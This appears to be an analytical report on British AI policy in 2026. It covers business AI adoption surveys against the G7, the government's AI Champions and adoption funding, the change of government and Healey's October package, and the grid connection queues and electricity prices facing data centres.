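| Government, January to April 2026 | A representative sample of businesses, by telephone | Use of AI | 32% |
| ONS, June 2026 | Firms with ten or more staff, excluding finance | Any AI technology on a list | 35% |
| British Chambers of Commerce and Atos, published March 2026 | Mostly small and medium-sized firms | Active use | 54% |
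| Yotzov and colleagues, published February 2026 | Senior executives, with more weight for large employers | Any AI technology | 71% |
| Intuit, published November 2026 | Small businesses | Regular use | 88% |

The ONS found that 55% of employed and self-employed people used AI for work or education in May and June 2026, well above the 35% of businesses. Some of these people used it for a course rather than a job. Others used it at work without their employer's knowledge, so the firm would not be counted as an adopter.

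### Britain against the rest of the G7

These results vary so much that a country's ranking can depend on which surveys are compared. British firms seem about twice as likely as American ones to use AI if the ONS's figure of 35% is compared with the 17% that the US Census Bureau reported in November 2025. But in the executives' survey, which covered both countries, the US was ahead, at 78% to Britain's 71%.

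The executives' survey is the better guide to which country is ahead, even if it overstates how many firms use AI, because it surveyed both countries in the same way. The Census Bureau asked firms of every size a single general question about the previous two weeks, while the ONS figure covers larger firms, which choose from a list of technologies that helps them remember what they use. Bick and colleagues estimated that about 34% of American firms would have counted as AI users in early 2025 if they had answered the European Union's survey, which also uses a list. On that rough estimate, AI use was about as common among American firms then as among British firms in June 2026.

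The comparison is more direct for workers. In January and February 2026, Bick and colleagues asked about 3,000 workers in each of seven countries whether they used generative AI for their job, meaning AI that creates text, images or other material on request. In the US 43% did, compared with 36% in Britain and 26% in Italy. Germany and France came between Britain and Italy.

They had asked the same question in May and June 2025, so their results also show which country was moving fastest. The US had the largest increase, at 3.6 percentage points. The share rose by between 0.1 and 1.1 points in Germany, France and Italy, too little to distinguish from chance in samples of this size. Britain's share also rose, but by less than America's, so Britain fell further behind the leader.

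The gap between Britain and the US is widest in the time workers spend using AI. Based on workers' own estimates, AI use took up 5.2% of all working hours in the US, roughly double the British share. If the British share is about 2.6%, raising the proportion of workers who use AI to the American level would lift it only to about 3.1%, assuming each user spent as much time on it as British users do now. The remaining four-fifths of the gap exists because American users spend more of their working time using AI.

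| Measure | Britain | Other G7 countries covered | Britain's position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workers using generative AI, early 2026 | 36% | US 43%, Italy 26%, Germany and France in between | Second of five |
| Rise in that share since mid-2025 | Less than the US | US 3.6 points; Germany, France and Italy 0.1 to 1.1 | Behind the US |
| Share of working hours spent using AI | About half the US share | US 5.2%; Germany, France and Italy less than a third of that | Second of five |
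| Firms using AI, according to executives | 71% | US 78%, Germany 65% | Second of three |

The US is ahead in every row, so Hale had good reason to call the target unrealistic. Britain leads the large European economies in workers' use of AI, a better position than the government's comparison with Germany suggests. But none of these surveys covers Canada or Japan, so they cannot be used to rank the whole G7 on any definition of "fastest".

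Britain's second place is also partly due to the kinds of work its people do. Bick and colleagues calculated what would happen if each European country had the same mix of occupations, industries, firm sizes and workers as the US. The gap with America would narrow in most of these countries but widen in Britain. British workers are more likely than Americans to be in the sort of job where people use AI, but they are less likely to use it than Americans in comparable jobs.

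Very small firms may be the exception to America's lead in AI use. Intuit found that small British businesses had overtaken American ones in regular use for the first time. Its 88% figure is hard to believe, but the ranking is more plausible, because Bick and colleagues found no consistent American lead among people in workplaces with fewer than ten employees. Sweden, which is outside the G7, shows that countries can rank differently on different measures, even in good data. In 2025, 9% of Swedish firms used AI to produce goods or services, compared with 7% of American firms, but American workers were more likely than Swedish ones to use AI in their jobs.

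Another round of the workers' survey would fairly test the pledge, at least against the four other G7 countries the survey covers. The last round ended on 2 February 2026, six weeks before Reeves's lecture.

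## The government's programme for spreading AI among firms

Reeves's adoption pledge came with very little support for ordinary businesses until 8 June 2026, when the government held its first AI Adoption Summit and announced a package of more than £200m. Six weeks later Reeves was out of office, and the new government abolished DSIT, the department responsible for much of the package.

The programme relied mainly on firms copying one another. Ministers wanted to find businesses that already used AI well, publicise what they had done, pay for some trials and expand the ones that worked. The government based this approach on research into how earlier technologies spread. It cited evidence that businesses learn best from their peers, that help designed for one sector works better than help for the whole economy, and that pilots can prevent expensive failures.

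### The Champions' plans

The eight AI Champions wrote plans for the priority sectors in the government's Industrial Strategy. Six appeared on the day of the summit, covering advanced manufacturing, clean energy, the creative industries, digital and technologies, life sciences, and professional and business services. The clean energy plan was interim because its Champion, Lucy Yu, was still reviewing how electricity networks could use AI.

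The financial services plan came out on 14 July. Defence, the eighth priority sector, has no plan, and techUK's *Chancellor’s AI Adoption Summit and Government’s AI Adoption Package* (2026) found no evidence that one was coming. techUK linked this to delays to the government's Defence Investment Plan. A simpler explanation may be that no Champion was left for defence, since two of the eight shared financial services and the other six wrote the June plans.

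Many of the proposals aim to show firms what works. Chris Dungey, the Champion for advanced manufacturing, wants "Lighthouse Factories" that use AI across their operations so that other manufacturers can learn from them. Katie Gallagher, the Champion for digital and technologies, is working with techUK on a library of successful uses of AI. In professional and business services, Shaheen Sayed proposed a quick check of a firm's AI security and a modelling tool that would let small firms estimate the effects of AI before paying for it.

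Dungey's plan also sets out a route for individual firms, which the UK government's *AI Champions' Adoption Plans* (2026) summarises as "Scan, Pilot, Scale". Suppose a company with 80 staff makes machine parts and has never found a use for AI. It would first look for a process to improve, perhaps after seeing a Lighthouse Factory that uses AI to predict when machines will fail. It would then test the idea on one production line, possibly with a grant, and extend it to the rest of the factory if breakdowns fell. To do this, the company has to hear about the scheme and spare a manager to run the test. It would probably also have to pay for much of the expansion itself.

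According to techUK, the plans identify five common barriers: skills gaps, weak leadership on AI, uncertainty about governance and assurance (checks that an AI system is safe and reliable), poor access to data, and difficulty moving from pilots to everyday use. Businesses also repeatedly told the Champions that firms do not know which uses of AI would be worthwhile, and the government added this as a sixth barrier.

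Firms face different barriers at different stages. A firm that has never seen a use for AI needs a convincing example from a similar business, while one with a promising pilot needs reliable data, clear responsibility for mistakes and managers willing to change how people work. Gallagher (2026) found in *AI Adoption Plan* that technology companies could usually get a chatbot or coding assistant running quickly but then struggled to build it into their main work. Data was less of an obstacle for these companies than for the wider economy, whereas the life sciences plan treats access to health data as one of the main constraints.

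Gallagher also reported a barrier that few of the business groups had mentioned in March. AI products change so fast that some firms delay large investments, fearing that the tool they choose will soon be out of date. More publicity about AI could make this worse, since announcements of better models give cautious managers another reason to wait. Businesses told Gallagher they lacked an easy way to identify trustworthy suppliers. Providing one would help more than publicity, as would shared standards.

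### Sectors that already use AI

The plans mostly cover the sectors that need the least persuading to use AI. In December 2025, 39% of digital and technology firms used it, compared with 25% of firms generally. The creative industries plan originally gave a figure of 51% for its sector, but that figure is no longer reliable. The Cabinet Office's *AI Champions’ AI Adoption Plans* (2026) records a correction on 16 November that fixed an error and brought the plan's figures into line with the ONS's methods.

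Construction, which had the lowest AI use in the ONS's survey, has no Champion or plan. Retail and hospitality have neither. The eight priority sectors make up a little over a third of the economy, as Hale pointed out, so the plans leave out most of it.

A reasonable argument for starting with the leaders is that AI may raise productivity most in sectors such as information technology, and that accountants and lawyers could pass on what they learn to clients in other industries. Gallagher argued that "depth of integration, not headline adoption, drives productivity", and firms that already use AI seem best placed to integrate it deeply. But a programme designed that way is poorly suited to raising the share of all British firms that use AI, which is one possible meaning of "fastest adoption in the G7".

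### Advice that ministers did not have to take

The government welcomed the June plans but called them "independent and not formally part of government strategy". It promised to consider the ideas and use them in its own policies. The plans' independence let the Champions say what their industries wanted without clearing it with the Treasury, but it also meant that ministers had not agreed to carry out any of the proposals.

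The government did fund some proposals. Gallagher's first recommendation was an Early Careers Jobs Alliance, in which employers, unions and young people would redesign entry-level jobs that AI is changing. The government gave it £20m on the day her plan came out, and Gallagher now co-chairs it with Mike Clancy, general secretary of the trade union Prospect.

The government gave financial services a firmer answer. *AI Adoption Plan* (Rees and Dhawan, 2026) made ten recommendations on subjects such as financial advice from AI and payments made by AI agents (systems that act for a user). The government accepted all those addressed to it, but did so six days before the change of prime minister. The government's website now labels the plan as a publication of the previous administration, and Healey's government has not confirmed that it feels bound by the acceptance.

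### What the £200m pays for

The largest item is £100m for BridgeAI, a programme run by Innovate UK, the government's innovation agency. According to the UK government's *Government to partner with tech companies, trade unions and industry leaders* (2026), another £53m would go to new adoption and innovation schemes, including more "Tech Towns" modelled on Barnsley. Each AI Growth Zone would receive £5m to help local businesses adopt AI and train workers. It is unclear whether the £20m for the jobs alliance is part of the £53m or additional to it.

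BridgeAI now concentrates on the Industrial Strategy sectors. It matches a business that wants to use AI with a British company that makes it, and the two apply together for a grant to test the product in the business's normal operations. The sectors include professional services, so the accountancy practice in Norwich, which had nothing to apply for in March, may now be able to get a grant, though a haulage firm probably cannot.

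The requirement to use British AI means the money is meant to support AI companies as well as their customers. A young AI company gets a customer and evidence that its product works, and the customer gets help with the cost and risk of trying it. These aims can conflict. If the best tool for the Norwich accountants is American, a grant that steers them towards a British one may help the AI industry but leave the accountants less productive than the American one would. The restriction does less harm where no established product exists and a firm would need something built for it anyway.

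The fund is also too small to raise national adoption much by itself. If the average grant were £50,000, for example, £100m would pay for 2,000 trials. Raising adoption by one percentage point among Britain's 5.7 million small businesses and self-employed people would take 57,000 new users, so each trial would have to lead about 28 others to adopt AI. Adoption rose by 16 points in a year without the fund, mostly through cheap or free software that needs no grant. BridgeAI could do more to deepen adoption, since testing AI in live operations is closer to changing how a firm works than subscribing to a chatbot is.

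Other measures in the package are meant to give firms the confidence to use AI. A new advisory AI Growth Lab would explain existing rules, beginning with legal services. A consortium led by BCS, the professional body for IT, would write a code of ethics and a skills framework for people who check AI systems. Free online training was already under way. On the day of the summit, ministers also published an AI Hardware Plan worth over £1.1bn, more than five times the value of the adoption package, but that money is for chips and computing.

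### Finding out whether it works

At the summit, Reeves launched the AI Economics Institute, a joint research body of the Treasury and DSIT. Its chair, Simon Johnson, studies how technology affects growth and jobs. The institute's job is to find out what happens when firms use AI, whereas many estimates of AI's effects start from the tasks it could perform. It does not set policy, so departments can ignore its findings, though that would be harder if the evidence were public and came from a body half-owned by the Treasury.

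The institute needs information that official surveys do not collect. Under the AI Adoption Insights Agreement, companies volunteer to share combined figures on how they use AI, without revealing commercial secrets. The government lists 33 signatories, including Rolls-Royce, HSBC and BT. Most are large, and several sell software or AI, among them Microsoft, Salesforce, Oracle and Sage. Only the British Chambers of Commerce represents ordinary small firms. The institute will therefore learn a lot about companies that were already keen on AI, but much less about why a small business might stop using it.

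A separate statement commits Google, Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI to work with the government on evidence. These companies can see how people use their products, including in small firms that would never sign a data agreement, but not whether those customers then earn more per hour worked. They also have an interest in figures that make AI look useful. To measure productivity, the institute would have to link the companies' data to tax or business records.

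Johnson also chairs a prize for employers that use AI in ways that help workers. It will have a shortlist of 50 organisations and three winners, and business school professors will write up the winners' methods as teaching cases. This is a cheap way to supply the examples that firms say they lack. But because only successful organisations will win, other firms will not learn from it which projects to avoid.

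The government promised to meet the Champions every quarter for the rest of their terms to follow progress and pick out pilots worth expanding. The first meeting should have taken place by early September, but that is not confirmed. The government also did not commit to publishing what was discussed, so the meetings might improve the programme without giving outsiders a way to check it.

techUK intended to supply some outside pressure. Its AI Adoption Coalition brings together seven other industry bodies, including Make UK, Energy UK and ICAEW, the accountants' professional body. Influence's *June AI policy update* (2026) lists its aims as sharing good practice, dealing with common barriers and working with the government on delivery. techUK went further and said the coalition would "hold Government to account".

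techUK is not well placed to judge these projects alone, because it is involved in them. It is helping to build the library of AI uses, leads the industry group advising the assurance consortium and belongs to the Early Careers Jobs Alliance. Its involvement does give it early knowledge of problems, and the other members have less reason to soften their criticism. A parliamentary committee or the National Audit Office, which checks public spending, would be more independent.

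### A new government and no DSIT

In her last major speech as chancellor, on 14 July, Reeves promoted the AI Economics Institute and a "serious plan on AI sovereignty", meaning support for British companies in important parts of the AI industry (Reeves, 2026, *Rachel Reeves Mansion House 2026 speech*). She did not repeat the pledge to lead the G7 in adoption, which she had restated five weeks earlier.

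Andy Burnham became prime minister on 20 July and made Healey chancellor the same day (Prime Minister's Office, *Ministerial Appointments*, 2026). His government moved much of DSIT's work to an enlarged business department, now called the Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade.

Responsibility for AI policy was split between departments. The business department published October's survey of AI adoption, but the Cabinet Office, which coordinates policy across government, is now the main publisher of the Champions' plans. The Cabinet Office also announced a Sovereign AI Fund investment in November, in *Sovereign AI and National Security Strategic Investment Fund backing British autonomous defence* (2026). Both departments issued *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI*, the speech Narayan (2026) gave in October as AI minister. On the same day, a third department,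 for digital policy and culture, joined the Cabinet Office in issuing *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026).

The publisher of a document is only a rough guide to who runs a policy, and as AI minister, Narayan gives firms one person to address. But the IoD had complained in March that policy was fragmented, and sharing AI among three departments and the Treasury is unlikely to help. When the Cabinet Office corrected the creative industries plan in November, the same web page still listed the financial services plan as due "this summer", although that plan had come out four months earlier. The lapse is small, but a company looking for its sector's plan could easily conclude that it did not exist.

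Healey kept the institute, and on 31 August he said at a meeting of G20 finance ministers in North Carolina that Britain would open it to cooperation with other G7 countries, according to the UK government's *£100 million competition to back British AI companies to fix public services* (2026). Cooperation might eventually produce figures comparing AI use across all seven countries, which the adoption pledge has always lacked. The £100 million competition would make the government an early customer for British AI in areas such as the NHS and defence, and the government would pay in advance where appropriate. The competition was a response to the complaint that small companies lose public contracts because they lack cash and a track record.

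### Healey's October package

Healey announced his own AI package on 24 October and added to it in his first Budget four days later. *UK AI cyber defence gets £130m in the Chancellor’s £600m+ package* (Stan, 2026) gave the first total as more than £600m, and *Budget 2026* (Koopman, 2026) gave the total by Budget day as more than £700m. Most of the individual sums come from HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026), and the last two security items come from Koopman.

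| Purpose | What the money is for | Confirmed amount |
|---|---|---|
| Security | Biosecurity, including a new laboratory (£165m); the AI Security Institute, which tests advanced models (£120m); a centre to find weaknesses in important computer systems (£70m); a National Cyber Shield (£60m); a unit to deal with AI agents that escape control (£40m); cyber security in public services (£24m) | £479m |
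| Support for AI companies | More money for the Sovereign AI Fund | £60m |
| Evidence on jobs and industry | Research into how AI will change work | £10m a year |
| Adoption by ordinary firms | No separate sum confirmed | Not confirmed |

Security therefore accounts for about two-thirds of the £700m. The proportion hardly changes if the £25m in the Cyber Shield for British AI and cyber security companies counts as business support instead. At least £160m remains for everything else, including chip design in Edinburgh, an AI centre in Manchester and the research on jobs. Any new money to help ordinary firms adopt AI would have to come from this.

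The Treasury argued that security spending would help adoption, because businesses will use AI more if they trust the systems around them. This is partly convincing. The FSB has found that most small firms worry about AI's risks, and a centre that finds weaknesses before criminals do could protect many companies that cannot afford their own experts. But small firms often have more ordinary worries that a biosecurity laboratory will not resolve, such as whether a fashion business owns a T-shirt it designed with AI.

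Tarek Nseir, co-founder of Valliance, made a point similar to Koopman's. He welcomed the attention to safety but said businesses needed clearer guidance. The June package had tried to provide some, so firms would probably gain more if the government carried it out than if it made more announcements.

### Whether the G7 target survived

In August, a few weeks after Reeves left office, Narayan told the CBI that the government still wanted Britain to lead the G7 in adopting AI. The new government therefore did not drop the pledge on taking office, but it is not confirmed whether Healey has adopted it as his own.

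His emphasis differs from Reeves's. In August he treated the other G7 countries as partners for the AI Economics Institute. In his statement on the October package he promised "a distinctively British approach to AI" that would protect workers and the national interest, and he told MPs in the Budget that AI showed why the state was needed. Reeves had used similar language about an active state, but she linked it to a race she wanted Britain to win. HM Treasury's *Budget 2026* (2026) leaves the government's longer-term vision to a 10 Year Plan and the next spending review, either of which could revive the target or replace it.

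Losing the target would affect firms little, because it had no measure, deadline or budget of its own, but losing the June programme would matter more. In the table below, "not confirmed" means it is uncertain whether the government or its partners have acted, not that they have missed the date.

| Commitment | When due | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Fastest AI adoption in the G7 | No date | Narayan repeated it in August; Healey's support not confirmed |
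| AI Adoption Plans for the priority sectors | June and summer 2026 | Seven published, one of them interim; none for defence |
| Final review of AI in electricity networks | Summer 2026 | Not confirmed |
| Government strategy for AI in clean energy | End of 2026 | Not confirmed |
| BridgeAI grants worth £100m | No date | Announced in June; first awards not confirmed |
| £5m for each AI Growth Zone | No date | Announced in June; payments not confirmed |
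| Quarterly meetings with the Champions | First by early September | Not confirmed |
| AI Economics Institute | Launched in June | Kept by Healey, with G7 cooperation planned |
| Data-sharing agreement with firms | Review after six months | Signed by 33 organisations; review due around 8 December |
| Early Careers Jobs Alliance | First report in autumn 2026, final report in summer 2027 | Launched with £20m; first report not confirmed |
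| Prize for employers that use AI to help workers | No date | Opened in June; winners not confirmed |
| techUK's coalition to hold ministers to account | Launched in June | Published assessment of progress not confirmed |

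## Electricity and computing capacity

Data centres needing about 73 gigawatts (GW) of power were waiting to connect to Britain's electricity grid in July 2026, according to *Curate* (2026), a consultation by the energy regulator Ofgem. Great Britain's peak electricity use the previous winter was 45 GW. *Britain's data centre boom is a queue* (Anthony at GridteamAI, 2026), a newsletter for building contractors, compared the 73 GW with the roughly 2 GW of data centres already connected.

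Power is scarce, as critics warned, and it is also expensive. But the shortage hurts companies that build data centres much more than businesses that want to use AI.

### From an empty site to a working data centre

A data centre developer first needs a site, preferably near fibre cables and a part of the grid with spare power. City AM counted more than 60 new proposals in England and Wales in 2025, and reported investor interest in old hotels and former coal mines.

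The developer then needs planning permission, usually from the local council. Koopman (2026), in *Ofgem warns on grid squeeze after Heathrow data centre approved*, reported in August that Hounslow Council had backed a data centre near Heathrow. It would need a grid connection big enough to supply tens of thousands of homes.

Very large data centre schemes may be able to bypass the local council. The ministerial statement *National Infrastructure Planning* (UK Parliament, 2025) described steps towards letting data centres use the national planning system for major infrastructure. The law firm CMS then pointed out that it was unclear which data centres would count as nationally significant. The government has since drafted a policy statement for data centres, but developers cannot rely on it until ministers finalise it.

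A developer with planning permission still has to apply separately for a grid connection. The offer gives a connection date, which may be years away if the network first needs new cables or substations. The developer also signs a contract to buy power, at a price that covers network charges and levies as well as the electricity itself.

Developers usually buy chips late in the process, because they are expensive and newer models soon outperform them. Chips bought five years before the power arrived would be obsolete by the time they could be used. The data centre also needs customers, either one technology company renting the whole building or many smaller firms sharing it.

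These steps depend on one another. A lender may want a signed contract from a customer before it funds the building, and the customer may want a firm date for the power before it signs. If that date slips by several years, the customer can go to another country, and the lender may then withdraw.

### How long developers wait

City AM reported in January 2026 that developers "routinely" faced connection delays of eight to ten years, particularly around London and the South East. techUK's *Ofgem outlines next steps for demand connections reforms* put the wait at "up to 8 years". techUK's longest wait is therefore the shortest in City AM's range, even though techUK represents data centre operators and has no reason to understate the problem.

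The government expects AI Growth Zones to bring power to data centres up to five years sooner, which suggests that some would otherwise wait more than five years. Neither Ofgem nor the grid operator has confirmed that eight to ten years is a typical wait, so it is safer to read that figure as describing bad cases than the whole country.

Many of the bad cases are probably in London. The city has around 80% of Britain's data centre capacity, Koopman reported, citing the Greater London Authority. Developers have requested about ten times as much electricity capacity as existing data centres there use.

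The grid operator had given 340 projects of various kinds a protected connection date, but Ofgem reported in February that the date or connection point would change for 210 of them, according to *Grid queue cut to 283 gigawatts, dates slip* (Anthony at GridteamAI, 2026). These projects were among the closest to completion.

### Why the queue is so long

Between November 2024 and June 2025, the queue of projects that want to take electricity from the grid grew from 41 gigawatts (GW) to 125 GW. Data centres make up most of it. Ofgem counted about 315 of them. The 206 that each want at least 0.1 GW account for 93% of the capacity that data centres have requested.

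Developers will not build most of the data centres in the queue. Ofgem estimated that building them all would cost £693bn, about 23% of Britain's GDP in 2025. That is more than Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft together were expected, as of February, to spend on AI infrastructure worldwide in 2026.

The National Energy System Operator (NESO), which runs the connection queue, forecasts that Britain will have 8.7 GW of connected data centres in 2036, up from 2 GW now. The increase of 6.7 GW is about 9% of the queue. NESO thinks the pipeline "is likely to significantly overstate peak data centre demand".

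Data centres also use much less electricity than their connections allow. If 2 GW of data centres ran at full power all year, they would use about 17.5 terawatt-hours (TWh). In 2024 British data centres took 4.5 TWh from the grid, roughly a quarter of that. Some of the difference is spare capacity for busy periods, and some is in buildings that are still filling up with customers.

Developers ask for so much grid capacity because joining the connection queue costs very little and a place in it can be worth a lot. Land rises sharply in value once it has planning permission and a grid connection, so some property firms secure both and then sell the site to a company that will build on it.

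Suppose such a firm applies for connections at ten sites. It may need to sell only one to make a good return, and it has little reason to give up the other nine. Network planners still have to allow for all ten, and a developer with money and a customer may have to wait behind those applications.

### How the reformed queue works

NESO has rebuilt the queue so that a project's place no longer depends mainly on when it applied. A company that wants to connect a wind farm or battery must show that the project is ready and that the country needs it. The overall queue fell from more than 700 GW to 283 GW, although most projects that lost a fixed date did so because their developers opted out of a firm offer.

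The reform helped some projects a great deal. New Energy World, an energy trade magazine, reported that network operators had brought forward 7.8 GW of generation by an average of six years. But NESO handled the process badly. *UK grid connections reform mishandled, regulator finds* (2026) described an official assessment in which the reform failed on multiple counts.

Data centres faced a weaker test because, as techUK explained, projects that take electricity from the grid only had to be ready and did not have to show that the country needed them. Between May 2024 and August 2025, developers changed at least 9 GW of connection requests from batteries to data centres. Several organisations told Ofgem that the reform had strengthened the incentive to switch, so tighter rules for batteries may have made the data centre queue longer.

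In July Ofgem proposed stricter rules for data centres. Any project above 40 MW would have to put up security of £237,500 to £712,500 for each megawatt requested. The developer would get the money back when the site received power, and lose it if the project collapsed or broke the rules. For a 100 MW site, the security would be about £24m to £71m, or 2.5% to 7.5% of the estimated £950m build cost, based on Ofgem's figures.

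The developer would also have to meet a series of milestones. It would need evidence of a credible customer, orders for electrical equipment with long delivery times, and enough money and technical skill to finish the project. A project that missed a milestone could lose its place even if it had planning permission.

In an earlier consultation, 63% of respondents supported some kind of fee. They preferred versions that returned the money in stages or increased the sum over time to the single payment Ofgem chose. Ofgem chose the single payment because it is simple to run and likely to put off speculators at the start. It conceded that a developer who has already put up the money would have less reason to drop out early if the project ran into trouble.

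The proposal should make it much more expensive to hold a place without intending to build. In *Ofgem* (2026), the law firm Simmons & Simmons expected it to achieve part of its aim and thought the fee could reach tens of millions of pounds for larger schemes. The sum would be higher still for the 40 largest projects, since a 500 MW site would need at least £119m. Big technology companies could afford that, but a smaller British developer with a sound project might struggle.

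Ofgem's consultation closed in September and the regulator planned to decide later in 2026, but a final decision is not confirmed. The government has also consulted on giving priority to strategically important projects. In September it announced a publicly owned body to speed up network construction, according to Enerdata's *The UK launches Great British Grid to accelerate network expansion* (2026). Faster construction matters because a shorter queue allocates existing capacity more sensibly but adds no new cables.

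### What the electricity costs

Britain had the most expensive electricity of 14 European countries for very large business users in the second half of 2025. These users paid 21.76p per kilowatt-hour including taxes, compared with 6.23p in France and a median of 10.47p, according to government figures in an article on the data centre queue by Anthony at GridteamAI. The comparison supports Reeves's admission about energy bills, but it does not rank Britain within the G7 because it excludes the US, Canada and Japan.

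A data centre that drew a constant 100 MW all year would use 876 million kilowatt-hours of electricity. This would cost about £191m at the British price and £92m at the median price. Over ten years, the £99m annual difference would exceed the £950m cost of building the site.

| Price paid | Pence per unit | Yearly bill for a constant 100 MW |
|---|---|---|
| Britain | 21.76p | £191m |
| Britain, less the largest planned AI Growth Zone discount | 19.36p | £170m |
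| Ireland | 15.02p | £132m |
| Median of the 14 countries | 10.47p | £92m |
| France | 6.23p | £55m |

Few sites would pay exactly these sums. A large buyer can negotiate its own contract, and a data centre that used only a quarter of its connection's capacity would pay about £48m at the British price. Sites built for AI probably run much closer to full power, because leaving expensive chips idle wastes money.

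In her lecture, Reeves cited two forms of price relief: a larger "supercharger" discount from April 2026 and the British Industrial Competitiveness Scheme from 2027. The supercharger was designed for energy-intensive industries such as steel. Neither scheme has been confirmed to cover data centres, so a developer would be unwise to count on the relief.

The electricity discount planned for data centres in AI Growth Zones would start in April 2027, subject to legislation. It would be worth up to £24 per megawatt-hour in Scotland and up to £14 in the North East. A data centre drawing a constant 100 MW would save at most £21m a year in Scotland and £12m in the North East. The Scottish site would still pay nearly twice the European median price.

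Anthony at GridteamAI thinks high electricity prices are the best single explanation for why so little of the queue has been built. High prices surely put off some investors, but they do not matter to speculators who never plan to run a data centre. The best-documented delay, at Loughton in Essex, happened because the site could not get enough power at any price.

At Healey's Budget in October, HM Treasury said the government would change its approach and put cheaper energy first, and admitted that the grid "has not kept pace with demand". The policy came with immediate help on bills, but cheaper electricity in the long run depends on networks and power stations that take years to build.

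### What has happened in the AI Growth Zones

The government had named five AI Growth Zones by January 2026 and reported £28.2bn of prospective investment in them. Dods Political Intelligence's *Do AI Growth Zones Deliver Locally?* noted that this figure consists mainly of commitments and forecasts, and that delivery has been uneven. City AM found in January that only one of the four zones it counted had begun preparing its site.

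Lanarkshire seems to have made the most progress. DataVita already runs a data centre there, which it is expanding while it builds a second. The Cabinet Office's *Lanarkshire AI Growth Zone secures £300 million investment* (2026) announced the finance in August. The money is a loan from a group of banks, and Telecompaper's *DataVita secures GBP 300 mln for data centres* reported that a £202m guarantee from the state-owned National Wealth Fund made it possible. Taxpayers could therefore have to cover up to two-thirds of the loan if DataVita failed to repay it.

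The eventual plan is far bigger, with on-site renewable energy for up to 500 MW of compute, according to a ministerial statement published by UK Parliament. At Ofgem's average cost of £9.5m per megawatt, £300m would pay for about 32 MW, or 6% of the 500 MW.

The government's headline figure for the North East was up to £20bn of investment. DSIT later said this was its estimate of the extra investment needed to use the site's electricity supply, not money that anyone had committed. According to *Zoned by the Applicants* (EuropeanPowell, 2026), DSIT gave this explanation in reply to a freedom of information request from Spotlight on Corruption, a campaign group. EuropeanPowell, a blogger, advised on the group's report.

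Ten large data centres in the region had received planning permission six months before the zone existed, and no others were planned. The zone may still help them get power sooner, but it did not bring about the projects. Computer Weekly reported in 2025 that the zone had secured £10bn in funding, so the headline figure had some basis.

| AI Growth Zone | Evidence of progress | Main uncertainty |
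|---|---|---|
| Lanarkshire | A working data centre, with £300m of loans to expand it and build another | Finance and power for the full 500 MW |
| North East | £10bn of reported funding, and planning permission for ten data centres | Whether any new capacity is running |
| South Wales | A first commercial commitment to take capacity | When construction and power will follow |
| North Wales | Designated in November 2025 without an investment partner | Whether a partner has signed |
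| Culham, Oxfordshire | One relevant planning permission in the district in 2025, down from five in 2024 | Whether the zone can attract projects |

The zones were supposed to speed up planning. Data Centre Review's *AI Growth Zones yet to accelerate planning activity, FOI data suggests* found no sign of this so far and said Culham was struggling to make progress. Planning permissions there fell, but the magazine cautioned that this does not prove the policy slowed development, since the zone was still new.

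Local opposition could become a bigger problem as more sites reach the planning stage. Ministers are considering whether to make data centre companies invest in nearby communities (Collins, 2026, *UK considering forcing data centers to invest in local communities*). Councils in the zones already have a financial reason to approve projects. The law firm CMS notes that they can keep all the growth in business rates, the tax on commercial property, for 25 years. A compulsory contribution would give residents a more visible benefit, but it would raise building costs in a country where power is already expensive.

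### Private projects outside the zones

American technology firms promised £31bn of investment in Britain in September 2025, including $30bn from Microsoft over four years. The companies' accounts do not break down spending by country, so outsiders cannot easily tell how much of this they have invested.

A missing grid connection can delay a data centre for years, as Nscale's project at Loughton shows. Nscale, a British company that rents out AI computing, planned to open the £2bn site in 2027. It needed 90 MW, but the local network company, UK Power Networks, said it could not supply that much before the early 2030s. These details come from InternetUA's *Запуск найбільшого ШІ-центру Британії відклали щонайменше до 2030 року* (2026), a Ukrainian summary of Cawley's *Nvidia-backed Neocloud Nscale faces years of delay* (2026). In March, the month of Reeves's lecture, the site was still a scaffolding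 yard.

Two weeks after the report, Microsoft withdrew from Nscale's planned data centre in Loughton. DCD's *Microsoft pulls out of delayed Nscale data center in Loughton, Essex* said the company would have been the site's anchor tenant and was the only customer Nscale had announced. EconoTimes' *Microsoft Withdraws From Nscale’s Planned Essex AI Data Center* (2026) reported that Microsoft declined to comment, though the power delay is the obvious explanation. Nscale told Ingham (2026), in *Microsoft pulls out of Nscale's £2bn Loughton AI data centre*, that it remained committed to the site. Leaving this project does not show that Microsoft has abandoned its other British investments.

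The Loughton project could not get power on time, even though it had a large company behind it, a well-known customer and the support of Keir Starmer, then prime minister. That makes it close to a test case for techUK's warning that energy policy does not match the country's technology ambitions.

Developers of about 100 data centres plan to avoid the grid by building their own gas power stations, according to InternetUA's summary. This could bring power sooner, but it makes the sites' energy costs depend on the price of gas and makes it harder for Britain to cut its carbon emissions.

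Other projects may have overstated the power they can get, which would make their announced investment a poor guide to future capacity. In July, Prolific North's *£8.2bn Scottish datacentre development running out of steam?* (2026) reported on a Guardian investigation, which found that a huge development in rural Scotland had misrepresented its plans to bring in as much power as a nuclear reactor produces.

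### Public supercomputers and the Budget deal

The government is also paying for computing capacity directly. June's AI Hardware Plan is worth more than £1.1bn, and the government also plans a £750m supercomputer, due in 2030, and a machine in Edinburgh.

Supercomputers of this kind mainly serve researchers, along with a few companies that the government selects. A university laboratory can use one to train a model it could not afford to train on commercial systems, and a young AI company can use one to test a product. An ordinary business, such as an accountancy practice, will not use one directly. Any benefit to it would come from better software that someone else developed on the machine, probably well after 2030.

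Healey announced a data centre deal alongside his October Budget. City AM presented the deal as a "bid to keep Britain's AI data in the UK". That aim is more about control over data than a shortage of computing capacity, and it fits Reeves's original case for domestic compute.

### Whether firms need AI to run in Britain

When a letting agent asks a chatbot to draft an advertisement, a data centre in Ireland or the US can handle the request. The distance adds a fraction of a second, which the agent will not notice. The agent also does not pay the British electricity price, because AI companies usually charge for the service rather than for the power each request uses.

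AI adoption has grown faster than domestic computing capacity. The share of British businesses using AI doubled in about a year, while NESO expects British data centres to use 5.4 TWh in 2026, only 20% more than in 2024. These figures aren't directly comparable, because data centres also run ordinary websites and store company records, but a shortage that seriously held back adoption should have shown up in the surveys. Firms that told the ONS what had delayed their use of AI were more likely to name a lack of expertise than a lack of computing capacity.

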